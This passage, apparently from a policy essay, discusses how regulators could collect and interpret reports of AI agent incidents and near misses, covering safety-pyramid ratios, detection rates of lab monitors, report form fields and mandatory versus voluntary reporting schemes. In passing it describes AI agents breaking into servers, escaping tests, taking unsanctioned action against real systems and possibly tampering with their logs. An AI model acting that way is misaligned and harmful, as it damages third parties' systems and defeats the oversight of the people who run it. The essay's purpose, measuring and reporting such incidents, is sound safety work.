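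In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that factories had 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found ten minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

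Critics doubt both the numbers and that conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody could check Heinrich's original records, and argued that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. A common example is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Managers had taken an improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe, but a count of slips and falls is little help in detecting an overfilling distillation tower.

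The same mistake is possible with AI. A lab could stop its agents from submitting stray web forms without getting any better at containing a model that breaks into servers. The ratio can also change with a single model release. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts to break out in each of two years, and safeguards stop 820 in the first year but only 500 in the second. Near misses fall by 39 per cent because successful attempts rise from 180 to 500. Regulators should therefore not use the number of near misses to forecast serious accidents. Near misses are still worth studying for their causes, and Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that reducing them can reduce harm.

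### Why more reports may not mean more events

The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = agent hours × events per hour × share detected × share reported

An agent hour is one agent working for one hour. Suppose the 1,000 near misses, break-ins and serious harms in the invented year were half the true total, because the labs' monitors missed the rest. The next year, the labs improve their agents and their monitoring, and customers use agents much more. The labs still report everything they detect.

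| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | 10 million | 30 million |
| Events per million hours | 200 | 100 |
| Events that happened | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share detected | 50% | 80% |
| Reports | 1,000 | 2,400 |

The agents cause half as many events per hour, yet the number of reports rises by 140 per cent. A newspaper could accurately describe this as a rise in AI incidents, and a regulator with only the reports could not explain it.

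Labs' monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, so the share could be quite different for agents that break into other systems, especially if they tamper with their logs.

A regulator can estimate the share of events detected by comparing two independent searches of the same runs. Suppose a lab's monitor flags 60 events in a sample of runs, human reviewers find 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 30 of the reviewers' 50 events, so it probably catches about 60 per cent of all events, which puts the total at around 100. This total will be too low if the monitor and the reviewers miss the same well-hidden events.

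Agent hours should be easier to measure because labs track computer use closely, but the incident reports required by the EU's Code of Practice, CIRCIA and SB 53 do not include them. Without them, comparing labs by their number of reports can mislead. A lab with 40 events in two million agent hours has 20 events per million hours, while a lab with ten events in 100,000 hours has 100 per million, though it sent a quarter as many reports. Labs would also need to give separate totals for hours in sealed containers and hours on the open internet, because the former are much safer.

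Britain's AI Security Institute has published figures that come closer to a rate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Other organisations could compare their results with these figures only if their runs were of similar length and difficulty and they also counted the runs in which nothing happened.

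### What a report should contain

Existing forms collect different information, which matters to anyone trying to combine the answers. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares 12 forms from labs, incident databases and security bodies such as CISA, on points including how people filing a report identify the system, describe the impact and provide evidence.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that handles uncertainty well. The person reporting marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, and describes what the system did without guessing at the cause. An identification number links the first report to later ones. They point out that the European Commission's template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company could give the day the harm stopped and another the day it fixed the system.

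But the template covers AI incidents of every kind. Its list of intended uses includes medical diagnosis and hiring but not security testing, so a lab would have to put an internal hacking test under "other". The form would need more specific fields for AI-enabled cyber events.

| Field | What the regulator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the event, the first alert, the first human review and the notice to the victim | See where any delay occurred |
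| The agent's instructions and limits | Separate deliberate misuse from uninstructed action |
| Model version, tools, network access and active safeguards | Ask other labs to check for the same fault |
| The flaw or credentials used, with any CVE number | Find others at risk |
| Owner of each affected system, and whether the owner knows | Make sure that victims hear about it |
| How the lab detected the event | Learn what monitors miss |
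| The safeguards that failed and the one that stopped the agent, if any | Judge which safeguards work |
| Where the lab has stored the original logs | Check the lab's account |

A first report could leave most of this blank, as long as it identified the victim, the method and whether the agent was still active. Even those details would have made it harder to treat OpenAI's warning to Australia as a routine bug report.

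The form also needs a rule for counting events. The Hugging Face episode, in which OpenAI's models also reached five other services, could count as one event or six. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds the same problem in public databases, which sometimes treat closely related events as one unfolding story. A sensible rule would require one report for each underlying failure, listing every affected system, so that officials could count either failures or victims.

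### What existing systems have collected

The public has so far learned almost nothing from official reports under the new AI laws. It knows that OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the German wiki, but it knows of no reports made under California's SB 53.

Public databases have far more entries, mostly from the news. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that such databases miss incidents that the media don't cover and include too many involving large, English-speaking companies. The 55 per cent rise could reflect more incidents, wider use of AI or more journalists covering the subject. A near miss inside a lab will seldom appear in these databases unless the lab announces it.

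The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares the official systems of 24 countries as they stood on 31 August. It finds that only about a quarter have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study looks for six things:

- an official channel for reports
- a legal duty to report
- explicit coverage of near misses or other early signs of danger
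- formal arrangements for sharing information
- published official records of specific incidents since 2024
- an official response to incidents listed in public databases

A country needs the channel, the duty and the published records to count as relatively stable. It does not need to cover near misses, and can reach even the top grade without this if it shares information and has responded to incidents in the databases. The share of countries that collect reports of near misses could therefore be well below a quarter. However, the researchers relied on public documents, so they could have missed a confidential scheme.

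Schwab and colleagues examined individual legal provisions in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier lab of their own, including the EU, Britain, India and Brazil. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend a reporting duty, but ten of the jurisdictions had no such duty of their own. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Outside the EU, no AI provider had a binding duty to report serious incidents.

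Several countries route AI incidents through older systems for reporting data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. Officials already know how to run these systems, but the original triggers still determine what must be reported. Schwab and colleagues note that an AI incident with no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however serious it is. They also conclude that officials cannot tell from the number of reports how many serious incidents occurred, because most of the rules leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined.

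### A mandatory tier above a voluntary one

Many industries require companies to report the worst events and invite voluntary reports of the rest. Wei and Heim explain why mandatory reporting alone may not be enough. Severe events are rare, much of what an industry can learn comes from smaller ones, and the people who know about the smaller events may not work for the company that has to report.

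Legal duties to report produce data. In one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers supplied an estimated 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law required them to. Voluntary schemes depend much more on goodwill. American railways copied NASA's aviation scheme, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a voluntary scheme could lose much of its coverage if one of them left.

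The mandatory tier needs a clear boundary with few exceptions. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari (2023), who found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. An exemption for authorised AI tests could create a similar loophole if it still applied after an agent had left the test.

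In the invented year, a mandatory tier covering unauthorised access and serious harm would produce 180 reports. If labs also volunteered 30 per cent of their near misses, the regulator would receive another 246 and spend 2,996 hours on all 426 reports. But labs would choose which near misses to volunteer, and they would probably rather describe a monitor that caught an agent within seconds than an escape that failed because a website happened to be down, which would make safeguards look better than they are.

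Dixon and Frase have argued for making labs report every incident and near miss, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Labs would then have no choice about which events to report, and the reports could reveal harms that look trivial individually but are serious together. It would also create more work for everyone, especially if officials had to read each report.

A less burdensome option is to require labs to send quarterly totals of near misses and agent hours, and leave the detailed accounts voluntary. The regulator could calculate rates from the totals and learn about causes from the accounts. Labs might still undercount, so outside evaluators would need to check the totals against a random sample of logs. Labs could send the detailed accounts to a separate body with no power to punish them, as pilots do with their reports to NASA. Wei and Heim write that regulators sometimes avoid asking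 for reports that might make them look bad.
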